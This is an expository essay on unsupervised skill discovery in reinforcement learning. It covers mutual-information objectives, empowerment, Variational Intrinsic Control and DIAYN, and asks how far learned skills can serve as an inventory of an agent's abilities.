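# Unsupervised skill discovery as an inventory of what an agent can do

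## Skills, repertoires and mutual information

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error. An ordinary reinforcement learner practices a task and receives a numerical score for how well it does. Skill discovery drops the task score and instead trains the program to learn many behaviors, mainly requiring that an observer could tell them apart. Researchers have mostly used these behaviors as a starting point for later training, since a simulated robot that already runs, hops and turns needs less practice to learn a real task. But the learned behaviors also look like a list of the robot's abilities, and such a list would be useful for agents whose abilities nobody fully knows. How far skill discovery can supply one depends on what "ability" and "list" mean, and on what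 the methods measure.

### Agents, policies and skills

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes the state s, picks an action a and arrives in a new state s′. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the state is roughly the position and speed of the body and the angle of every joint, and the action is a force at each joint. The dynamics of the environment, p(s′|s,a), give the probability of each new state. Normally a reward, a number attached to each step, defines the task, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over an episode. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

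*Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi et al., 2022) points out that somebody has to define and tune a reward by hand for each behavior they want. Skill discovery replaces the task reward with an extra input to the policy, a variable z, which is called latent because its values have no meaning until training gives them one. The resulting network is a skill-conditioned policy, π(a|s,z). *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta et al., 2018) defines a skill as this policy with z fixed. The variable may take one of N discrete values or be a vector of real numbers. In the usual setting, described in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), the algorithm draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), the skill prior, at the start of each episode and holds it constant to the end.

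Running skill z produces a trajectory τ of states and actions with probability

p(τ|z) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ,z) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

Only the policy term contains z. The dynamics are the same for every skill, so any difference between two skills must come from the agent's choices. The state distribution p(s|z) measures how often skill z visits each state, with later visits discounted. Two values of z can still have the same state distribution, because a network could ignore z and do the same thing every time. The training objective is designed to prevent this.

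### Entropy and mutual information

The objective comes from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). With natural logarithms, these entropies are 0.69 and 2.30 nats. Taking the exponential of an entropy in nats gives back the number of equally likely outcomes, here 2 and 10. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about the skill that remains after an observer has seen a state.

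Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that one quantity brings about the other, and it comes out the same from either side:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The first line shows that mutual information is large when there are many skills to choose from and the state makes it easy to tell which one is running. The second shows that it is large when the skills together visit many states but each skill visits only a few. Both lines equal zero if all skills visit the same states equally often.

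An example from Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, shows how mutual information relates to the number of distinct things an agent can do. The agent has three skills. The first always ends in state s₁, and the second and third always end in s₂, so intuitively the agent can do two different things. If the first skill runs half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, H(Z) is 1.04 nats. H(Z|S) is 0.35 nats, because an episode that ends in s₂ is equally likely to have come from either of two skills. The mutual information is the difference, 0.69 nats, which is the logarithm of 2, so its exponential is exactly two. If all three skills run equally often, the exponential drops to about 1.9, because two thirds of the episodes now end in s₂.

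This exponential is the effective number of skills. Gregor and colleagues interpret their training signal the same way, as the logarithm of the number of different things the agent can do from its current state. Eysenbach and colleagues instead use "effective number of skills" for the exponential of H(Z) alone, which counts the skills in use whether or not they differ. The mutual information version is more useful for listing abilities because it discounts duplicates, but it needs some care with continuous quantities. Belikov shows that the mutual information between an action and its outcome can grow without limit as noise shrinks to zero, and an infinite count is of little use for describing what a robot can do.

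Mutual information measures how many skills an observer can tell apart, however small the differences between them. A simulated ant can therefore score well by holding a slightly different pose for each skill z. Park and colleagues designed their method to address this weakness.

### How a discriminator gives a lower bound

The two lines are equal but lead to different algorithms. Some current methods, including the one in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), start from the second because H(S) then appears explicitly in the objective and pushes the agent to explore. Many others start from the first because, as Belikov explains, predicting z from a state is an ordinary classification or regression problem with a simple, known target distribution, while modeling the states that a skill visits can mean modeling whole camera images.

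Even the first line has a term that nobody can compute exactly. By Bayes' rule,

p(z|s) = p(s|z) p(z) / Σ p(s|z′) p(z′),

where the sum runs over all skills z′. The formula needs the full state distribution of every skill. Those distributions depend on dynamics that the agent knows only from experience, and they shift whenever the policy changes. So Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to guess the skill from the state, and put its guess where the true probability should stand. The substitution has a cost of known sign. Averaging over skills and the states they visit,

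E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the guess lies from the truth, and it is never negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller, which leaves

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

This is the variational lower bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. It falls short of the mutual information by exactly the average divergence between the true posterior and the discriminator's guess, as *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) states, so the gap is zero when the two are equal. The bound became attractive for agents because, as *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out, an agent can estimate it by acting and averaging over the outcomes, without a formula for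 the dynamics.

In practice, the expression inside the brackets becomes the reward. While running skill z, the agent receives log q(z|s) − log p(z) for each state s it visits, where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to that skill. The discriminator learns to predict the skill from the state, while the policy learns to reach states that make the skill easier to predict. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is ln 10, or 2.30 nats per step, if the discriminator always gives the right skill a probability of one, and zero if it gives all ten the same probability. If it always gives the right skill a probability of one half, the reward is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 nats per step, which corresponds to an effective number of five skills.

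The discriminator's average score can only underestimate the mutual information, so a high score is evidence of distinguishable skills, while a low one may only mean that the discriminator is poor. A poor discriminator also affects training. In *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) observed that a discriminator has little data on a state the agent has just reached for the first time, so it predicts the skill badly and the agent receives little reward there. The reward therefore discourages the exploration that would raise the true mutual information.

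A more general limit comes from sampling. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), drawing on work by the researchers behind *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), gives a theorem that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. The effective number of skills is that same exponential, so the bound needs roughly one sample per skill counted. This limit is less severe for skill discovery because the theorem concerns bounds that must hold for any distributions, whereas here the designer has chosen p(z) and knows H(Z) exactly. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) makes the related point that the bound becomes a usable estimate once this entropy is known. Methods that start from H(S) lack this advantage because H(S) is not known beforehand.

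### Why anyone would want an inventory

Strouse and colleagues describe skill learning as a way to acquire "rich repertoires of behavior". A repertoire is the set of behaviors an agent can perform. An inventory is a list meant to represent that set, but it can be very inaccurate.

The best-known case is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained two teams in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them; seekers earned the reverse. Nothing in the reward concerned boxes or ramps. After about 25 million episodes the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Some 75 million episodes later the seekers were using ramps to get in, and within another 10 million the hiders had learned to move the ramps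 to the edge of the arena and lock them there. By 380 million episodes the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" it to the shelter, although the researchers had believed that locking the ramps was the last stage. Surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was gripping.

People found box surfing by watching the agents. Baker and colleagues expected this method to become "intractable" in larger environments, so they proposed replacing it with a suite of tests for abilities they believed their agents might learn, such as navigation and construction. Such tests are a sensible way to measure progress, but they would not have revealed box surfing, which came as a surprise, because someone has to think of a skill before they can write a test for it.

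Knowing everything an agent can do is harder when its training tasks are generated automatically. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained on a changing stream of games in XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds. One of these agents had played 700,000 different games. The researchers then put an agent in a world where the target was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation their training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. Luck clearly played a part, and the researchers left open whether the agent was searching for a ramp or throwing objects out of habit when confused. They learned of the behavior only because they had built that world by hand.

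Since then, people have let models set more of the tasks. In *SIMA 2* (2025), one large pretrained model proposes tasks in virtual worlds, another attempts them and a third scores the attempts. Agents can also learn the hide-and-seek strategies faster. *AgentGarten* (2026) reports similar tool use from pretrained agents that review their own games. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that systems built to keep producing novelty become harder to predict as it accumulates. If so, a list written before training will become outdated.

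Eysenbach and colleagues write that skill discovery partly answers the hard question of what an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment. Park and colleagues go further and write that learned skills "can effectively demonstrate the agent's capability in the environment", though whether this is true depends on what capability means.

### Three senses of "can do"

In the widest sense, an agent can do whatever its body and environment permit. A few of the XLand test tasks were impossible even in this sense, for human players as well as for the agent. Some required the player to make an unwilling opponent hold an object, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

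A second sense covers what a learner could be trained to do. One XLand task asked the agent to lead another player, who wanted to stay close to it, onto a particular floor. The trained agent never managed this at first, but it succeeded consistently after about 30 minutes of further training. Agents trained from scratch with the same budget earned nothing on most of the tasks in that comparison, so "could be trained" always assumes an unstated starting point and amount of practice. Gregor and colleagues, who set out to find everything an agent can achieve, distinguished this sense from the first by noting that a possibility is of no use to an agent that cannot learn to exploit it. Belikov makes the same distinction in terms of information. The greatest influence an agent could have on its next state, called empowerment, is a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions. The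 influence that one policy actually exerts cannot exceed it.

In the third and narrowest sense, what an agent can do is what one trained network already does without further learning. The XLand agent could get up to a floor with one improvised ramp, at least once, but it failed where it needed several. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a more precise definition, written with language models in mind. They say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Requiring reliability rules out a single lucky success with a ramp. The "if" clause includes abilities that a network shows only when it receives the right input. "Trying" is unusually easy to define for a skill-conditioned policy, because it means running the policy with the right z.

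Skill discovery bears on the three senses unequally. It trains a new network, and a skill that this network performs proves that the body permits the behavior, that a learner can acquire it, and that this particular network has it. It doesn't prove that a different network in the same body has the skill. A behavior that is absent from the results may still be possible and learnable, and another agent may already be capable of it. The sentence from Park and colleagues therefore holds for the agent that learned the skills, as a partial account of what it can do.

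### Four tests of an inventory

The yardstick for the methods that follow is home-made, four tests taken from no standard in the field: distinctness, completeness, attribution and readability.

An inventory is distinct if no behavior appears in it twice. Mutual information measures this directly, and the three skills that amount to two are an example of an inventory that is not distinct. A high score does not guarantee that a person would consider the skills distinct. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different.

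Completeness means that nothing is missing. It is the hardest of the four to check, because a proper check requires the very list one is trying to write. Mutual information does not help much, because it can never exceed H(Z). A method with fifty values of z therefore yields at most fifty behaviors, however many the agent has. One partial check is state coverage, the share of some part of the state space that the skills visit between them, although somebody has to choose the part. Another is whether new entries have stopped appearing. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model invent tests for itself, and concluded that the list was unfinished because about a fifth of the model's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds.

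Attribution requires that the skills in an inventory belong to the agent being examined. If an engineer wants to know what a warehouse robot's controller can do, but trains a new network in a simulation of the robot, the resulting skills belong to the new network, not to the controller. Harding and Sharadin raise a subtler version of this problem for language models, which is whether the hidden prompts, content filters and sampling settings around a network count as part of it. They conclude that these do not, and treat them all as background conditions. An inventory made under one set of conditions may therefore not describe the same network under another.

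An entry is readable if a person can tell what it is. A hand-written test is easy to read because its author named the ability before measuring it. A discovered skill is identified only by a number or a vector, and people add labels such as "hopping" or "backflip" after watching recordings. One person could label fifty skills in an afternoon, but a continuous z has infinitely many values, so nobody can watch a recording of each one.

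## Variational Intrinsic Control: counting the states an agent can reach

Gregor and colleagues at DeepMind developed Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) in 2016 to find out which options an agent has in a given state. An option is a skill that the agent runs until it takes a special termination action. The state at that moment is the final state, s_f. Gregor and colleagues cared about what an option achieves, so they treated two options as different only if they lead to different final states.

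Earlier researchers usually looked for a few options useful for one task. Gregor and colleagues wanted to find as many as possible, and argued that the larger set would still be manageable. Many sequences of actions end in the same state, so there are far fewer options than sequences. A network can also place options with similar results close together, so a planner only has to choose a neighborhood.

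"Variational Intrinsic Control" counts only the options that the agent knows how to use, so it uses the narrowest sense of "can do". The paper argues that an agent using this count to decide where to go should prefer states where it expects to have the most control after further learning, even if it has more control somewhere else now.

### Empowerment

The quantity that VIC estimates is older than the method. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a goal that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Othello players, similarly, do better on average when they have more legal moves. Counting moves is too crude in general, though, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So Klyubin and colleagues treated a sequence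 of n actions as a message that the agent sends through its environment to its own sensors, and asked how much of the message could arrive. For an agent in state s, the answer is

E(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

where the maximum runs over every way of distributing probability among the action sequences. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel. Klyubin and colleagues named this one empowerment.

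When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject. For example, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put on an open grid has 25 two-step action sequences, but they lead to only 13 cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. Its empowerment is lower next to a wall, where it can reach fewer cells.

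When outcomes are random, an exact calculation requires searching for the best distribution over all action sequences, and with five actions there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps. In 2015, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* used the variational bound to make larger problems tractable, but the agent still had to choose its whole sequence in advance. As *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains, VIC replaced the fixed sequence with a skill π(a|s,z). An agent running a skill can react to what happens along the way.

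### Learning explicit options

Gregor and colleagues proposed two algorithms. The first gives each option its own value of z. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, set out its training loop line by line:

1. In its current state s₀, the agent draws a skill z from the prior p(z|s₀).
2. It acts using π(a|s,z) until it terminates in s_f.
3. The discriminator q(z|s₀,s_f) guesses from the first and last states which skill was running, and a training step moves its guess toward the right answer.
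4. The agent receives the reward r = log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀).
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward, and the prior shifts toward skills that earned more than expected.
6. The final state becomes the next starting state.

The reward is the variational bound on mutual information, and the algorithm infers which skill was running from the final state alone. It keeps a running prediction of the average reward from each starting state, which it uses as the expected reward in step 5. That average also estimates the mutual information, so training produces an estimate of how many options the agent has in each state.

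### How the reward becomes a count

Gregor and colleagues explain the reward r as the logarithm of a ratio of two counts. If the agent chooses evenly, 1/p is the number of skills it can choose from. 1/q is roughly the number of skills that could have led to the observed final state. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of groups of skills with different results.

Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills. The first two end in different states, and the other two both end in a third state. After the first or second skill, a perfect discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, so the reward is log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. After the third or fourth, it assigns probability ½ to each of those two skills, so the reward is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The average reward is 1.5 bits, which corresponds to 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83 effective skills, slightly fewer than the three states the agent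 can reach.

As with the three skills earlier, the count falls short because too many episodes end in the shared state. Learning the prior corrects this. The first two skills earn more than the average of 1.5 bits, so the agent draws them more often and the other two less often. This continues until each final state is equally likely, for instance with skill probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Every skill then earns the same reward, because 1 ÷ 1/3 and 1/2 ÷ 1/6 both equal 3, and the effective number of skills is 3.

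The difference can matter more than this example suggests. If 99 of 100 equally likely skills end in the same state and one ends somewhere else, the effective number is about 1.06, while the best prior gives 2. Rounding 1.06 down to one behavior would miss the rare one, which may be the most important to know about.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves, from potential empowerment, the most that any set could achieve from the same starting state. They also show that giving skills equal probabilities doesn't lower the achievable mutual information when z is continuous, because the policy can assign a third of the values of z to each of three final states. With a small number of discrete skills, the policy can't always divide them evenly among the final states. Most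 later methods still fix the prior at equal probabilities, partly because a learned prior can collapse onto a few skills. Strouse and colleagues also do this, and their main measure of success is two to the power of the average reward in bits.

### Thirty options in a noisy grid

Gregor and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a grid where, after each step, the agent had a 20 percent chance of being pushed in a random direction. The agent had 30 skills, all equally likely to be chosen. Each skill had a 5 percent chance of ending at each step, so it lasted about 20 steps on average. After training, each skill took the agent to its own small area of the grid. They published a map of these areas but did not report an effective number.

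The policy in this experiment was a linear function. When Gregor and colleagues used neural networks instead, the algorithm failed. They suggested that the reward is noisy and keeps changing, because the discriminator is still learning what each skill means while the policy is learning to carry it out. Training worked again once they alternated between holding the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned and holding the policy fixed as the discriminator learned. Even then, only some runs succeeded when z was continuous. The agent also explored poorly, since it received little reward in states the discriminator had not yet seen.

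Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, points out another drawback. Someone has to choose the number of skills before training, and a sensible choice depends on how many states the agent can reach, which is what the method is supposed to measure.

### Implicit options

The second algorithm has no z. The agent follows an ordinary policy that takes account of everything it has observed so far, h, and a second network guesses each of its actions from h and the final observation x_f. The reward for an episode is

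r = Σₜ [log q(aₜ|hₜ,x_f) − log π(aₜ|hₜ)].

The agent gets a reward for an action if knowing where the agent ended up makes the action easier to guess. If the action makes no difference to where the agent ends up, the average reward is zero.

Suppose an agent takes two steps along a line, going left or right with equal probability each time. After left-left, its final position reveals both actions, so each contributes 1 bit. After left-right, the agent is back where it started. The final position then gives no information about the first action, which contributes 0 bits, but together with the first action it determines the second, which contributes 1 bit. The average over all four sequences is 1.5 bits, or 2.83 effective options, the same as with the four skills, because two of the four sequences end in the same place. If the agent instead repeats its first step with probability 2/3, the three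 final positions become equally likely and the number of effective options rises to 3.

This version is easier to train because actions have the same meaning throughout, whereas "skill 7" has no meaning until the networks learn one. The guessing network can also learn from any experience, including random wandering, because it only has to predict the actions that led to an episode's final observation. After training, the same network works as a policy for reaching a chosen x_f. Gregor and colleagues point out that the final observation then serves as an explicit option. An entry in this inventory would be a picture of the result, which is easier to read than a number.

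### How many states the agents reached

The largest maze was a grid of 25 by 25 cells, divided into four rooms with narrow doors between them. A randomly moving agent rarely leaves its starting room in 25 steps. The trained agent went straight through the doors, and its final positions were spread almost evenly over the cells within range. The average mutual information was 6.0 nats, or about 403 reachable states. In a simulated 3D environment that the agent saw only as small color images, twelve actions gave 5.4 nats, or 221 states.

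Movable objects quickly increase the number of states an agent can reach. In a 6 by 6 grid with three blocks to push, the agent reached 7.1 nats in 15 actions, or about 1,200 states. Since the grid has only 36 cells, most of those states come from different arrangements of the blocks. The agent first learned to walk to different cells, and later learned to move the blocks.

Another experiment tested whether the count includes things outside the agent's control. The agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one, while the environment picked a random image of the new digit each time. The images could form 60,000² pairs, but the digits only 100. The agent reached 4.6 nats, or 99.5 states, so it had learned which images show the same digit without being told. In a separate test, adding two objects that drifted at random around the four-room grid left the count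 unchanged. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) explains why this should happen, with a theorem showing that features an agent cannot influence do not affect its empowerment.

The counts are less exact than they look, because Gregor and colleagues give the mutual information to only one decimal place. A value of 4.6 nats could correspond to anywhere from about 95 to 105 states, and for the block world the same rounding covers a range of more than a hundred states.

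### Acting with and without feedback

An open-loop agent commits to its actions in advance, and a closed-loop agent looks at the state before each one. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the difference between the two would be small in most situations. Gregor and colleagues tested this on grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. They used the implicit algorithm for both agents, but showed the open-loop agent only the first and last states. The table gives the effective number of states each agent could reach.

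| Grid | Cells per side | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, feedback increased the number of states the agent could reach almost tenfold. Noise still reduced that number, since without it the agent had reached about 403 states in the same four rooms with the same number of steps. Measuring the agent in a simulator without noise would therefore greatly overestimate what it could do in a noisy environment.

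Gregor and colleagues also built a grid where acting without looking is dangerous. Its main area resembles a chessboard. On squares of one color only left and right are safe, and on the other color only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap that is hard to escape. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which color it is standing on. Open-loop empowerment, calculated exactly, was low on the chessboard and fell as the action sequences grew longer, so a narrow corridor nearby scored higher. The closed-loop agent learned to cross the chessboard safely and reach different parts of it. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) also prefers the closed-loop measure because it reflects what an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can do.

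### Bias in random environments

The implicit algorithm has its own problem when outcomes are random. Kwon defines an implicit option as the complete trajectory, including the states the environment produced along the way. Its mutual information with the final state is then the sum of what the final state reveals about the agent's actions and what it reveals about the environment's random transitions. Gregor and colleagues' reward omits the second part, which is zero in a deterministic environment but adds up over the length of a trajectory in a random one.

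Kwon compared the original algorithm with two corrected versions. One learns the probability of every transition, which requires knowing the number of states. The other approximates the transitions with a mixture of bell curves, whose number and width Kwon chose by trial. All three reached the maximum in small deterministic worlds, but only the corrected versions did in random ones. In a random grid with 35 small rooms, the original never reached the distant rooms, while the bell-curve version reached all of them.

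Missing rooms are a serious fault in an inventory, but Kwon's correction also counts outcomes the agent doesn't control. A complete trajectory includes its final state, so the quantity Kwon maximizes is the entropy of the final states. If an environment ignores the agent and flips a coin to decide between two final states, Kwon's measure gives one bit, or two options, while the original reward correctly gives zero. An agent can therefore raise the corrected count by seeking out random outcomes as well as by gaining control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines closed-loop empowerment using directed information, which measures only what passes from actions to later states, so the value in the coin example would again be zero.

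### Are different end states different abilities?

VIC merges any two skills that end in the same state, so every entry in its inventory has a different end state. Whether the entries are distinct abilities is harder to say. Klyubin and colleagues had already asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, since the page ends up the same but the reader feels something different. Their answer depended on whether the agent's own sensors could detect the difference. VIC uses those sensors only at the start and the end, so, as Strouse and colleagues note, its skills differ in their destinations regardless of the path. If the final state recorded only a hide-and-seek player's position, VIC would count walking up a ramp into the shelter and surfing in on a box as one skill.

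In other cases VIC's count is too high. A person watching the block world would probably say that the agent can walk around and push blocks, rather than list 1,200 abilities. The 100 pairs of digits come from two abilities, changing the first digit and changing the second.

Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, tried to get closer to the everyday idea of a skill. Picking up a pen on a plane and picking up a football on a field are in a sense the same skill, they argue, although the final states have little in common. VIC's discriminator sees the starting state and could in principle learn such skills, but it tends to ignore the start because the final state is enough to identify the skill. Relative VIC therefore adds a second discriminator that sees only the final state, and rewards the agent with the difference

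r = q(z|s₀,s_f) − q₂(z|s_f).

Relative VIC rewards the agent when an observer needs both the start and the end to recognize the skill. With a simulated two-jointed arm, each VIC skill brought the arm to the same pose from wherever it started, while each Relative VIC skill turned the joints by a certain amount. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers placed the character in the lower part of the screen, which it had probably never visited in training. The VIC skills often did nothing there, while the Relative VIC skills behaved more like directions that work anywhere. A second agent that could use the Relative VIC skills learned faster in most of six Atari games, though the results were mixed.

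Both methods learned 16 skills in these comparisons, so the number of skills doesn't show which kind of list a method produced. It is also a poor guide to usefulness. Ji and colleagues prove that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to new tasks when the number of states is finite and the tasks favor no particular direction. The guarantee fails in continuous environments, where an agent can have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing from it on a given task. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) nonetheless proposes effective empowerment as a measure of capability for language model agents, since it requires no list of goals. The measure can be used to compare agents, but a higher score doesn't identify which additional things an agent can do.

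## DIAYN: telling skills apart by the states they visit

VIC's explicit options were hard to train with neural networks, and Gregor and colleagues tested them mainly on small grids. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues applied the same idea to simulated robots in "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN). DIAYN draws skills from a fixed uniform prior, has the discriminator judge every state instead of only the last one, and rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new methods, and their comparisons show what kind of list of skills it produces.

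### The objective

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the skill to determine which states the agent visits, so their objective includes I(S;Z). They also wanted an observer to recognize a skill by its states and not by its actions. Their example is a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an onlooker can't tell how hard the arm is gripping it, so a firm grip and a loose one shouldn't count as two skills. The objective therefore subtracts I(A;Z|S), which is what the action reveals about the skill to someone who already knows the state. To encourage exploration, it adds H(A|S), the entropy of the actions when an observer knows the state but not the skill:

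F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

By definition, I(S;Z) is H(Z) − H(Z|S), and I(A;Z|S) is the difference between H(A|S) and H(A|S,Z). When both are put into the objective, H(A|S) cancels, which leaves

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

H(Z) is largest when all skills are equally likely, which a uniform prior guarantees. H(Z|S) is small when the state reveals which skill is running. H(A|S,Z) is large when each skill chooses its actions almost at random. This last term, which has no counterpart in VIC, affects which states the skills visit. A skill that moves randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them, and the discriminator will then confuse the two, so skills can only be both random and recognizable if they keep some distance from each other.

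As in VIC, the discriminator's guess q(z|s) replaces the true probability p(z|s), which turns the first two terms into the reward

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

DIAYN can maximize the third term without a discriminator because its reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, already maximizes the entropy of the actions along with the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the entropy a weight of 0.1. They tested different weights with a point moving around a box. With a low weight, the skills traveled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. Raising the weight made the visited states more varied, until the skills became so random that the discriminator could no longer tell them apart.

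With a uniform prior, −log p(z) is the same number for every skill, but it still affects what the agent learns because log q(z|s) is never positive. Without the constant, the agent would receive a penalty at every step and would do best to end the episode quickly, for example by falling over. Adding the constant keeps the reward at zero or above as long as the discriminator does no worse than chance.

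Training follows the same loop as in VIC, except that the prior never changes and every new state gives the agent a reward and the discriminator a training example.

The policy and the discriminator both do better when states reveal the skill, so they cooperate. Strouse and colleagues compare this to communication, where the policy encodes the skill in a trajectory and the discriminator decodes it. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that cooperation makes training more stable than it is in methods where two networks compete, although they have no guarantee that training converges.

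### Why DIAYN fixes the prior

Eysenbach and colleagues found that a learned prior shrinks the list of skills in practice, although in principle it improves VIC's count. They call this the "Matthew effect", a sociologist's term for the rich getting richer. When they let the prior adapt, they set p(z) proportional to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. If the discriminator consistently gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3, the agent will run the first three times as often. The extra practice makes the first skill still easier to recognize, while the other has little chance to improve.

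They tested this on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. With a learned prior, the agent soon used only a handful of its skills. In experiments with 50 skills on the half-cheetah and two simpler systems, learning the prior cut the effective number of skills about tenfold.

The comparison with VIC is good evidence that a learned prior can collapse, but it doesn't show that DIAYN found 50 different behaviors. The effective number of skills is the exponential of H(Z) alone, so a fixed uniform prior over 50 skills scores 50 by definition, even if all of them do the same thing. The version of VIC tested was also DIAYN with a learned prior, not Gregor and colleagues' own program.

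### What judging every state changes

DIAYN rewards a skill at every step, whereas VIC rewards its explicit options only when they end, so the learning algorithm gets much more frequent feedback in DIAYN. Rewarding every step also lets DIAYN treat two routes to the same place as different skills, which VIC would count as one.

The skills may still overlap for a while. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues started the agent in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. All the skills went down the hallway, where the discriminator could not tell them apart, and then spread out in the room. The reward was low in the hallway, but the agent was trained to maximize total reward over the whole episode.

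DIAYN's discriminator receives one state at a time, so it can't use the order of the states. If the state recorded only a robot's position, the discriminator couldn't distinguish clockwise from counterclockwise laps around a block. *Discovering Temporal Structure* explains that a later method, VALOR, removes this limit by using a discriminator network with memory that processes the whole trajectory.

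### What the simulated robots learned

The half-cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump, turn in place, flip onto its back and walk along many curves, but no skill made it walk in a straight line.

Eysenbach and colleagues also scored every skill on each robot's standard task, which is mainly to run forward. Many half-cheetah and hopper skills scored well, although the agent had never received the task's reward. Other hopper skills fell over immediately. No ant skill scored above 1,000, which is roughly what the ant gets for doing nothing. Algorithms that train directly on the ant's task reach as much as 2,000, so its body can do better. DIAYN therefore missed running straight ahead, one of the first abilities a person would expect on a list of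 what the ant can do.

The discriminator also offers a way to search the list. Given a recording of some behavior as a sequence of states, it can pick the skill most likely to have produced them:

ẑ = argmax over z of ∏ₜ q(z|sₜ).

Eysenbach and colleagues used this to make the half-cheetah imitate recordings. The discriminator found good matches for standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but none for a handstand. In 600 further tests on simpler systems, the imitation was closer when the discriminator gave its chosen skill a higher probability, and closer with 50 skills than with five. This method lets a person check whether the list of skills contains a particular behavior without watching every skill, but they must already have the behavior in mind, as they would to write a test for it.

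### The designer sets the length of the list

With a uniform prior over N skills, mutual information can be at most H(Z) = log N, so the designer's choice of N limits how many skills the inventory can contain. If 50 skills reach this maximum, the agent has at least 50 distinguishable behaviors, but it may have thousands. If they fall short, either the environment doesn't allow 50 distinguishable behaviors or the algorithm failed to find them.

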